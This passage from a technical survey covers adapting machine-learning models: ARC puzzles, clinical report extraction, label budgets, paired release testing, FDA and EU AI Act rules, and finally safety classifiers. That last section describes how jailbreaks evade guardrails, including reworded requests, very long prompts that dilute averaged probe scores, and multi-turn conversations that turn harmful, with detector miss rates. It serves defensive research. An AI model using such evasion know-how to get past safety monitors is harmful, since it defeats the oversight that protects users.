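*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original ARC puzzles, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. A year earlier, the best competition entry had scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

At least one top entry used the solved examples differently. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents, all running an open language model, write and test programs that transform the grids. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. A program that can't reproduce the solved pairs is wrong, so labelled examples can be used to check answers as well as to train the model.

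The contest's computing limits also mean that time spent training a LoRA leaves less time for reasoning. Entrants have four graphics processors for 12 hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or 12 minutes on one processor per puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters can generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in that time if none of it is spent on training.

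ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. Frieder's system does no training on the test games. Its agents write down the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out, and read these notes later. What a model can carry forward strongly affects its score. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, but 70.3% with the standard software.

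Small models are still trained on each puzzle. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a 48-million-parameter system that scored 32.5%, and removing its temporary LoRA lowered the score by 7.5 points. Researchers are still studying how much of this training is worthwhile, for example in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). A small model may need its weights updated to learn a rule that a large model can infer from the examples in its prompt. The technique is still relevant to hospitals and law firms, which often want small models that run on their own computers.

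### Reading clinical reports

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, tested fine-tuning on the routine hospital job of turning written reports into rows of a research database. For a breast pathology report, the model had to state the tissue examined, whether there was cancer on each side, and which type. A report counted as correct only if every field was right.

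The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, separately for each of four kinds of report. One annotator's answers on the test reports served as the reference. As a human benchmark, the researchers had a second annotator, a trained medical student, label the same reports.

| Reports | Llama, not fine-tuned | GPT-4, not fine-tuned | Second annotator | Llama, fine-tuned on the full training set | Training reports needed to match the second annotator |
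|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 42.9% | 84.0% | 75.5% | 91.5% | 100 |
| Kidney pathology | 75.0% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 95 |
| Prostate MRI | 28.5% | 93.1% | 83.1% | 91.5% | 43 |
| Bone marrow pathology | 76.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 72 |

Training each fine-tuned model took one to three hours on a single graphics processor and cost $0.80 to $2.40. The section on budgets uses a figure of $10 for a three-minute expert judgement, so a single label costs more than the whole training run. An older tool for breast reports, built with conventional machine learning, needed more than 6,000 annotations to reach 90%.

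The report counts in the last column are rough. Liu and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of each training set. The 43 prostate reports and 72 bone marrow reports are each a quarter of their training set, the smallest share tested, so fewer might have been enough. The 95 kidney reports are the whole training set. The kidney test set had only 72 reports, so the fine-tuned model's score has a wide interval, from 77.8% to 94.4%.

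These counts also leave out the labelled reports, from 71 for kidney to 293 for breast, that the researchers used to write prompts and choose settings.

The learning rate is the setting to check first. Averaged over the four kinds of report, accuracy was 89.3% with a learning rate of 0.0001, 80.3% with 0.00001 and 5.0% with 0.001. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 55.8%, so the highest rate removed most of its existing ability. The number of passes through the data and the size of the LoRA made little difference.

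Matching the second annotator is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements between annotators and attributed 48.7% to human error, such as overlooking a lymph node mentioned in a long report, and 39.4% to ambiguous reports. The model could learn the first annotator's habits from the training labels, while the second annotator had to guess them, which probably explains part of the model's lead.

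Accuracy can also hide failure on rare cases. Only 16 of the 218 bone marrow test reports described usable samples of untreated myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder. Missing all 16 but classifying every other report correctly would give 92.7% accuracy on this question, slightly above the second annotator's 92.2%. The fine-tuned model scored 96.9%, or about seven errors, so it must have found at least nine of the 16.

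Whether to train one LoRA per task or share one depends on the tasks. A model fine-tuned on all four kinds of report together averaged 85.5%, compared with 90.0% for separate models. Most of the difference came from kidney reports, which made up only a tenth of the combined training data and on which the shared model scored 73.6%. Sharing also hurt performance on ARC, where the puzzles look alike but each follows a different rule. It helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where some tasks are closely related. For example, some sorting problems have three objects and others have five, and training on either improves performance on the other.

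### How many labels it takes to beat a general model

Iqbal and colleagues, whose work on changing class frequencies appeared earlier, also measured how many labels a trained classifier needs to overtake a model that needs none. That model was Jev, the commercial system that gives a probability to each option on a list. They compared it with three systems that learn from labels:

- **DeBERTa-v3-large** is a pretrained text model with a new classification layer on top. It knows a lot about language but nothing about the classes, so it has to learn each one from examples.
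- **Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA** is a general language model with four billion parameters. QLoRA trains a LoRA while the original weights are stored in compressed form, here at four bits per weight, which saves memory. The model reads the name and description of every option, so it can attempt the task before any training.
- **Word counts with logistic regression** is a cheap classical method that learns which words and word pairs go with each class.

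The score is macro-F1. For each class, it combines how many of the class's members a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that class, then averages the results over all classes. In the table, a system overtakes Jev at the smallest tested budget where the whole 95% interval for its lead is above zero. Ranges run from the last budget that failed this test to the first that passed.

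| Task | Classes | Jev's score | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen with QLoRA needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 75.2 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 97.8 | not reached with 14,939 | 500 to 2,500 |

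The word-count method overtook Jev only on hate speech, somewhere between 500 and 1,000 labels. With 100 labels, Qwen scored 7.0 points higher than Jev on hate speech and 8.5 points higher on financial sentiment.

In the two assistant tasks, the models chose among about 20 options that always included the right one. A real assistant has to narrow down the options itself first, and would make mistakes doing so.

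As in the clinical study, these budgets exclude the labels used to choose settings. Iqbal and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with a fifth of each budget set aside for this purpose. DeBERTa overtook Jev at the same budgets as before, but with 100 labels its score on financial sentiment was 51.0 instead of 64.3. On requests to a general assistant, Qwen with 2,500 labels now only matched Jev instead of overtaking it.

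The second run also changed how long the models trained, which mattered on tasks with many classes. On the 150-class task with 1,000 labels, DeBERTa scored 77.4, compared with 51.5 on the original fixed schedule, which probably stopped too early. Stopping early can also leave a model badly underconfident. With 2,500 labels on the original schedule, DeBERTa was right 82.0% of the time on this task, but its average confidence was only 31.7%. If a bank sent every message below 90% confidence to staff, this classifier would save very little work.

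### What sets the number

The number of classes accounts for part of the spread in labels needed. DeBERTa needed 20 times as many labels for home-assistant requests as for hate speech, but the number per class was similar, at 39 to 78 for home-assistant requests and 33 to 83 for hate speech. With 100 labels on the 150-class task, at least 50 classes had no example, and DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev.

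With the same 100 labels, Qwen scored only 2.6 points below Jev. Qwen had already scored 93.9 on that task without training, so fine-tuning only had to improve answers that were mostly right. A base model that can use the class definitions therefore saves far more labels than any example-selection method covered so far, at least when there are many classes with informative names.

DeBERTa needed 167 to 417 labels per class on question types, several times as many as on hate speech. One likely reason is that the score it was compared against, Jev's 92.2, was already high. Iqbal and colleagues can't separate the effect of Jev's score from that of the number of classes, because Jev happened to do best on the tasks with more classes. The texts also differ in subject and length.

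A model's starting accuracy is a poor guide to how many labels it needs. In the clinical study, Llama before fine-tuning was worst on prostate reports, at 28.5%, yet it needed the fewest labels for them. On kidney reports it started at 75.0% and needed the whole training set. When all fields have to match, one systematic mistake, such as a misread instruction, can make nearly every report wrong, and a few dozen examples may be enough to correct it. Correcting scattered mistakes on unusual reports takes many more. Reading 20 wrong answers before buying labels would show which kind of mistake the model is making.

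More labelled examples don't help if their labels follow a different rule from those in the target data. Nimble-9B, a Qwen model with a LoRA trained on 2,676 synthetic examples of general decisions, scored 12 points below the original Qwen on financial sentiment, mainly because it labelled neutral news as positive. Its recall on neutral sentences fell from 64% to 36%. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may be based on a different definition of "neutral" from the test labels, which reflect investors' views, but they couldn't inspect the vendor's data to check.

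### When a prompt is enough

Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it beats a good prompt, but many comparisons test the original model with a poor one. On financial sentiment, Qwen3.5-4B without fine-tuning scored 63.5 with a related model's prompt format and 73.1 with a plain multiple-choice format. After QLoRA training on 100 labels, it scored 83.7, a gain of 20.2 points over the first prompt and 10.6 over the second.

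Neither Liu and colleagues nor Iqbal and colleagues gave the untrained models any solved examples. Their results show that fine-tuning beats prompting with instructions alone, but ten good examples in the untrained model's prompt might have narrowed the gap. Of these groups, only Akyürek and colleagues used the same examples for both fine-tuning and prompting.

Fine-tuning beat prompting by 7.3 points overall, but the gains varied by task. It improved 12 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks by at least two points, and some of those, including matching brackets, by 20 to 50 points. On the other 15 tasks, prompting did better or was less than two points behind. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on evaluating logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. That task requires several steps of reasoning, and the model had to answer immediately, with or without fine-tuning.

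This comparison dates from 2024 and used a small model. Larger models that reason before answering can probably learn more from the examples in a prompt, as the recent ARC entries suggest, so the case for training on ten examples is likely weaker now. There is less reason to expect the same with hundreds of labels, because long prompts are expensive and a model may not use every example in them.

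A project can check whether it needs fine-tuning by using labels it already has. It can put five to ten varied examples in the prompt, try two or three formats, and score the best on the held-out target set. If the result meets the required accuracy and the number of cases is modest, fine-tuning is unnecessary. Prompting is most likely to be enough when the model already does the task well and the examples mainly show the answer format or a few borderline decisions.

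Fine-tuning is worth trying when prompting falls short and the model's mistakes follow a pattern, such as failing to apply a local labelling rule. It also suits a small model that must handle many cases cheaply. With only about ten examples, the method of Akyürek and colleagues will probably work better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the examples should stay in the prompt afterwards. With 100 or more, ordinary LoRA training worked well in the clinical study. Either method can weaken the model's safety training and its other skills.

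Privacy and stability can determine the choice of model regardless of accuracy. GPT-4 matched the second annotator on three of the four kinds of report without task-specific training, and did better than the fine-tuned model on prostate reports. Liu and colleagues still prefer the small fine-tuned model because it lets patient records stay inside the hospital and its weights don't change unless someone changes them. The company behind a hosted model can update it at any time, so a prompt that has passed testing may need to be tested again.

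## Testing the adapted model before and after release

An adapted model should replace the deployed one only if it does better on cases that neither model was trained on. The easiest way to check is to run both models on every case in the held-out target set and count how many cases each gets right that the other gets wrong.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose the deployed model gets 140 of 200 held-out cases right and the adapted model gets 156. The adapted model has corrected 24 of the old errors and introduced 8 new ones. With b errors corrected, c introduced and n cases in total, the gain and its 95% interval are

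$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the gain is 8 points, with an interval of about 2.6 to 13.4.

Testing each model on its own sample would make the comparison less precise, because one sample might contain harder cases than the other. With 200 different cases for each model, the margin would be 8.6 points, too wide to rule out zero gain. Matching the paired margin of 5.4 points would take about 500 cases per model, or 1,000 labels instead of 200.

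A team loses this advantage if it computes a separate interval for each model's accuracy and checks whether the two overlap. In this example, the intervals run from 64% to 76% and from 72% to 84%. Because they overlap, the models appear tied, even though the paired interval excludes zero.

The formula becomes unreliable when the models differ on only a few cases, so an exact test is safer then. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the 32 cases, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time.

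As with PORTAL's choice between fixes, only cases on which the models disagree can show which is better. A team that has no labels yet can therefore run both models on 200 random cases and pay to label only those where the predictions differ. With two classes, that means 32 labels in this example. However, those 32 labels don't show how accurate either model is.

An expert should also review each of the 8 new errors. If most are missed melanomas, correcting 24 false alarms may not make up for them.

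### When the average hides a loss

Nomiya and colleagues' colonoscopy study, from September 2026, is a good example. Its models sort small patches of an image into background and four kinds of lesion, from low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal tissue) to deeply invasive cancer. The researchers compared models from Sendai Open Hospital with new ones that they trained at Hirosaki University Hospital. The new models raised accuracy on Hirosaki's patches from 71.1% to 77.0%, but recall moved in both directions:

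| Class | Lesions at Hirosaki | Recall, Sendai models | Recall, Hirosaki models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 67.5% | 41.7% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 30.1% | 16.0% |

Background makes up 65% of the patches, so a model that labelled every patch as background would be 65% accurate. On lesion patches alone, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 42.4%. But the share of invasive patches that the models gave either invasive label fell slightly, from 30.2% to 27.9%.

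Recall for high-grade dysplasia fell partly because the Hirosaki models applied that label to about half as many patches as the Sendai models. When they did apply it, they were right more often (43.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the Sendai models). High-grade lesions make up 57% of Sendai's lesions and 31% of Hirosaki's, which may explain some of the difference. A different cut-off might recover some of the lost recall, but with more false alarms.

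The result for deeply invasive cancer is much less certain. Its 6,234 patches come from eight lesions, so misclassifying just one lesion that the model previously classified correctly would produce a fall of roughly 14 points.

The Hirosaki models started from a general image model, not from Sendai's models, so the study can't show what further training of Sendai's models would have done. The falls in recall aren't forgetting, because the new models had never learned from Sendai's lesions. Sendai had 17 deeply invasive lesions and 20 superficially invasive ones, about twice as many as Hirosaki, so starting from its models might have preserved some of what they had learned about these rare classes.

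To catch such losses, a team can count the errors corrected and the errors introduced in each important class and subgroup, such as a scanner or an age group. It should also count false alarms, which rose in some of the freezing-of-gait cohorts while overall agreement improved. The list of subgroups needs to be short and fixed in advance, because among 20 subgroups with no real change, about one will look significantly better or worse by chance.

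Finding no new errors in a rare class is weak evidence of safety if the class has few cases. When none of m cases has gone from right to wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of such errors is about 3/m. For 30 melanomas with no new misses, that limit is about 10%. Lowering it to 2% takes about 150 melanomas, again with no new misses, which usually means adding confirmed cases from the hospital's records.

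### Leakage between training and test cases

Sendai's original test had a different fault, an overlap between training and validation patches. Neighbouring patches shared three-quarters of their pixels, so a model could score well by recognising tissue from the training patches. Recall in that test was at least 97% for every class.

A much higher score in testing than in use is the usual sign of leakage. The direct check is to split the data again by patient and see how far the score falls. At Hirosaki, Nomiya and colleagues kept all patches from each lesion in the same set, which prevents overlap between patches of one lesion, but two lesions from one patient could still be divided between the training and test sets. Comparing image features across the split will also find near-duplicates, such as the same scan saved under two names.

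Related cases also make an interval too narrow, even when the split is clean. If each lesion has k patches and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number of independent patches is about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Hirosaki's 142,878 patches come from 402 lesions, or about 355 each. If patches from the same lesion have a correlation of 0.5, the full set carries as much information as roughly 800 independent patches. A team can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole patients a few thousand times, recalculating the gain each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

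Software can also exclude difficult cases from a test before the model is run. The filter that Nomiya and colleagues inherited from Sendai discarded patches that were too bright, too dark or blurred. At Hirosaki it removed many that experienced endoscopists could still read, and a looser rule raised the number of lesion patches from 39,859 to 50,064. An audit also found two images missing from the analysis, one because of an extra suffix in its filename. Every test report should state how many cases the software excluded and why.

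### Using the test set too often

Each time a team uses test results to choose a setting, the test set becomes a little more like training data. If 20 versions of a model all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 85% on a test of 200 cases. Versions of one model share many errors, but even with a correlation of 0.7 between their scores, the best would score about 3 points above its true accuracy.

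It is easy to miss when images from one hospital inform both the design choices and the test. Nomiya and colleagues chose their looser filter after looking at Hirosaki's images and fixed the length of training after preliminary runs. They avoided the most obvious problem by not picking the best training pass from the final validation results. But choices based on the same hospital's images can still make the result look better than it is, and measuring that effect would require testing on new lesions.

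A team can avoid fitting its choices to the whole held-out set by sealing part of it. Someone outside the training team keeps the labels for the sealed cases and runs the final candidate and the deployed model on those cases once. A much smaller gain on the sealed cases than on the open ones suggests that the team has been fitting its choices to the open ones. If the candidate fails this final test, the team needs new sealed cases, because it has learned something about the old ones from the result.

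### Forgetting and false confidence

Testing on target cases doesn't measure losses on source data, so a test for forgetting needs a fixed set of old cases, including rare ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 old cases, the adapted model gets 30 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. If the project can accept a loss of at most 2 points, the model hasn't passed, because the interval includes larger losses, even though the measured loss isn't statistically significant. The project can then test more old cases or return to training, perhaps with replay of old data.

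A hospital often doesn't have the vendor's source data, but it can still run the original and adapted models on unlabelled inputs from the original distribution and count how often their predictions differ. Accuracy on those inputs can't have fallen by more than that share, so if 1% of predictions change, accuracy has fallen by at most 1 percentage point. A high share doesn't prove that accuracy fell, but it is a reason to consider paying for labels on the inputs whose predictions changed.

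The adapted model's confidence scores should be checked separately from its accuracy. Training on a small sample can push probabilities towards 0 and 1 without improving the predictions. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The change becomes visible in use, when a rule such as "send everything below 90% confidence to a doctor" sends far fewer cases than before.

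To test for overconfidence, the team groups held-out cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If the model averages 95% confidence on 60 cases and gets 48 of them right, its accuracy there is 80%, give or take 10 points, so it is overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing the order of the classes. The team should fit T on validation labels and keep the sealed cases for checking the result.

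### Running the new model beside the old one

Many medical models are never tested on live cases. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) found 34 papers on models built from large US collections of patient records. Only four of the models had reached deployment or prospective validation, and one barrier was the need for local recalibration.

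A silent run is a cautious first step. The adapted model receives the same live inputs as the deployed one, but staff see only the deployed model's output. This can reveal faults that don't show up in a prepared test set, such as a file the software can't match or a prediction that arrives too late to be useful.

The run also allows a cheap second comparison of the models. If they disagree on 16% of 1,000 live cases, labelling those 160 cases costs $3,440 at the $21.50 price from the section on budgets, compared with $21,500 for the full set. For a two-class task with a true gain of 8 points, these labels would give an estimate of the gain to within about 2.4 points. Even without labels, a much higher rate of disagreement than in the held-out set suggests that the live cases differ from the test cases.

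A silent run can't show how staff will react to the new predictions. It can also mislead if the labels come from patients' later outcomes. When the old model's warning leads to treatment that prevents a crisis, the new model's warning about the same patient looks like a false alarm.

Other software may also depend on the model's output. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a "high-risk" score means. The ward alarms may then get worse, although nobody has changed the second system. The silent run should therefore also feed the new scores into a copy of the second system.

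### Release rules and rollback

The team should write down its conditions for release before it sees the final results. For the skin classifier, they might be:

- The whole interval for the paired gain lies above zero.
- The interval for melanoma sensitivity rules out a loss of more than 5 points.
- The interval for accuracy on old cases rules out a loss of more than 2 points.
- Average confidence falls within each group's interval for accuracy.

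The test needs enough cases that a good model is likely to pass. If the models disagree on 16% of cases, a model with a true gain of 8 points would meet the first condition about 82% of the time with 200 cases, but one with a true gain of 4 points would meet it only 29% of the time. Failing a test of that size often means the team needs more labels, and isn't enough reason on its own to discard the model.

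To allow a quick return to the previous version (rollback), the hospital keeps the old weights with their image processing and thresholds, and practises the switch before release. With LoRA, removing the added matrices restores the original weights exactly if the hospital has kept the two separate, but any downstream threshold that changed with the new model also has to change back.

The plan should also state when to roll back to the old model. A crash or a cluster of missed cancers justifies switching back at once and investigating afterwards, but a slow decline should be investigated first because the old model may have declined too.

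### Watching for further drift

After release, regularly labelling a small random sample of cases shows whether accuracy is holding up. Suppose a clinic labels 20 random cases a week, expects an accuracy of 88%, and raises an alarm whenever the last 100 labels contain more than 20 errors. If accuracy hasn't changed, each check has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, a check based on 100 labels collected since the fall will raise the alarm about 85% of the time. If it has fallen only to 83%, the chance is about one in six, so detecting small declines requires a longer window.

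These labels cost about $22,400 a year at $21.50 each, but $164,000 at the radiology price of $158. A clinic that can't afford that can label fewer cases and accept slower detection. Mistakes reported by staff can't replace the labels, because staff notice some errors more than others.

Checks that need no labels can catch some problems between rounds of labelling. A sudden change in image brightness, predicted class shares or average confidence can reveal a new scanner within a day. Concept shift may leave all of these unchanged, so randomly sampled images still need to be labelled.

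An alarm is a reason to look more closely before retraining, because with weekly checks the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is several times 0.7%. The clinic can immediately label another 100 random cases and run the current model, the original model and any free fix on them. It should adapt the model again if the loss is real, matters in practice and remains after the free fixes.

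The weekly labels can then go into the new adaptation set. The second round also needs a new held-out set, since the first one contains the kind of data that the clinic no longer receives. The old set is still useful to test for forgetting.

### What US regulators ask

For a medical device, each update may also need a regulator's approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review planned changes along with the device. According to FDA slides, the legal basis is section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

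The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan include the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission for each one. This final guidance dates from August 2025 and isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

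A manufacturer planning to fine-tune its model for new hospitals could use the plan to specify which layers may change, how many labels each site must collect, how to split them by patient, and which losses would block release. Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers when they do, as well as duties on device labelling and quality systems. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased device on its own shouldn't assume that the manufacturer's plan covers the change.

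The approach is spreading to other countries and may extend to generative AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

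### What the EU AI Act asks

Under the EU's AI Act, an update to a released system is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and the change must either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. This is the current definition, as given in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

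Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that has changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using it. *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them during the original assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's plans.

Fine-tuning on local labels may or may not count as a substantial modification. Schnurr's examples of changes that may affect compliance include retraining that alters accuracy for different subgroups, so a paired test by subgroup is useful legal evidence as well as good practice. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. Reassessing the system may not require repeating every test, because the EU's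 general product guidance doesn't require new tests for aspects that the change leaves unaffected.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside assessment under existing safety law, including many medical devices. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A model that a hospital installs in 2027 and adapts in 2029 might therefore come under the Act because of the adaptation.

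The Act doesn't define how large a change in accuracy counts as substantial. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on this, which were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. The Commission must also provide guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Meanwhile, a provider that expects to adapt its model at each new site can describe the procedure, the tests and the permitted range of performance in its first assessment. A broader description takes more work at the start but means fewer later updates could require another assessment.

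## Safety classifiers and the security of adaptation data

A hospital's data change because its scanners, patients and staff change, but some classifiers receive inputs that people have changed on purpose to evade them. One example is a guardrail, a small model that many companies put in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. Anyone whose request it blocks can reword the request and try again, so the guardrail keeps receiving attacks that its training data didn't contain.

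A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its safety rules. A new jailbreak usually puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, which is covariate shift. A news event or a new law can also cause concept shift, where requests that the guardrail was right to allow a month earlier become harmful.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts from 2023, and over the following nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own predictions cut the average share missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts blocked. Weekly retraining on true labels did no better.

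Pseudo-labelling can compound a model's errors, but it worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label each new week's prompts correctly. Some of that slowness may come from how the dataset was built, since the researchers produced about three-quarters of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 known ones according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they expect self-training to fail on a completely new kind of attack.

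### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe is a kind of safety classifier that needs less computation than others. It uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model already computes internally as it processes a text, so it adds very little to the computation needed to run the model.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on the activations of four open models to tell correct answers to US medical licensing exam questions from false ones. On new questions from the same exam, the average AUC was 0.775. It fell by 0.12 on a second collection of exam questions and by 0.21 on a third, from Indian entrance exams, where the probes did only slightly better than guessing. These losses are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the layer that worked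 best on the US test questions.

Other changes reduced performance less. Moving to new medical specialties lowered it by 0.03. Rewriting the US questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or casual chat lowered it by 0.095 on average, and training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 of that, or 64%. The mixture used the same number of exam questions as before, so the gain came from the variety of styles alone.

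The Indian questions remained difficult when the researchers rewrote them in the US format. By elimination, they suspect the difficulty comes from how the exam's wrong answers were written. If so, the probe had partly learned to recognise one exam's style of wrong answer, and a project can't detect that kind of dependence until it tests on another source.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that simple probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, which suggests that the activations had not lost the information despite the failure. The relation between the activations and the correct answer changed from one kind of data to another, so labels from the target distribution should help.

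Sometimes a classifier does poorly on new data largely because its threshold no longer fits. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the best probes for users' intent had an average AUC of 0.918 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. Yet with a fixed threshold, all five kinds of probe scored below 3% on one unfamiliar dataset, because their outputs had shifted to a different range. A few dozen labels would show whether a new threshold is enough.

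### Long and multi-turn attacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations. The table compares these probes, on different test inputs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

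| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
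| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The long prompts contain up to a million tokens, mostly harmless computer code, and the arithmetic of averaging explains the first row. If a probe gives each token a score s and averages all n of them,

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

then a harmful request of 100 tokens supplies 10% of the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.01% in a prompt of a million. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a million harmless tokens offer a million chances for one to score high by accident. The probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window is a compromise. (An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that it learns, and still suffers from dilution.)

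Adding long prompts to the training data more than closed the performance gap between long and short attacks, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The window design did nearly as well without new data. Project teams should therefore check whether their classifier can represent the correct answer before paying for more examples.

Multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful, were harder to detect. The attention probe missed more than a third of them, even though its training data included such conversations. Including long prompts in the training data reduced the miss rate only to 29.3%.

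When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. The window probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and, at that rate, raise around 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues reduced total errors by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, though the margins of error are wide.

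### Learning a new threat from a few examples

When a new threat appears, a team often has only a handful of examples. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) took five examples of a new safety rule and added the 100 most similar examples from older rules. They reported gains of 7 to 17 F1 points on moral judgements and 9 to 13 AUC points on toxic comments. On the rule about harm, F1 rose from 31.0 to 38.4, compared with 31.1 after fine-tuning on the five examples alone and 31.5 after adding 100 random old examples. Most of the gain evidently came from the similar examples, but 38.4 is still a poor score.

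Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* that looks for unfamiliar prompts itself and trains on them. It turns each prompt into a vector of features f(x) and measures how far that vector lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where prompts vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guardrail treats the prompt as new and updates a LoRA adapter.

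The researchers tested ten kinds of jailbreak, using about 50 prompts of each kind for updates and holding out 50 for testing. Detection peaked after a median of two prompts (range 2 to 38). After the updates, the guardrail caught 99% of the held-out attacks on average and at least 90% of every kind. Without any updates, LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, caught 12% to 50% of the attacks in three of these kinds. F1 on familiar prompts stayed at about 85%, changing by at most 0.4 points. Full fine-tuning caught every attack but left F1 at 80%.

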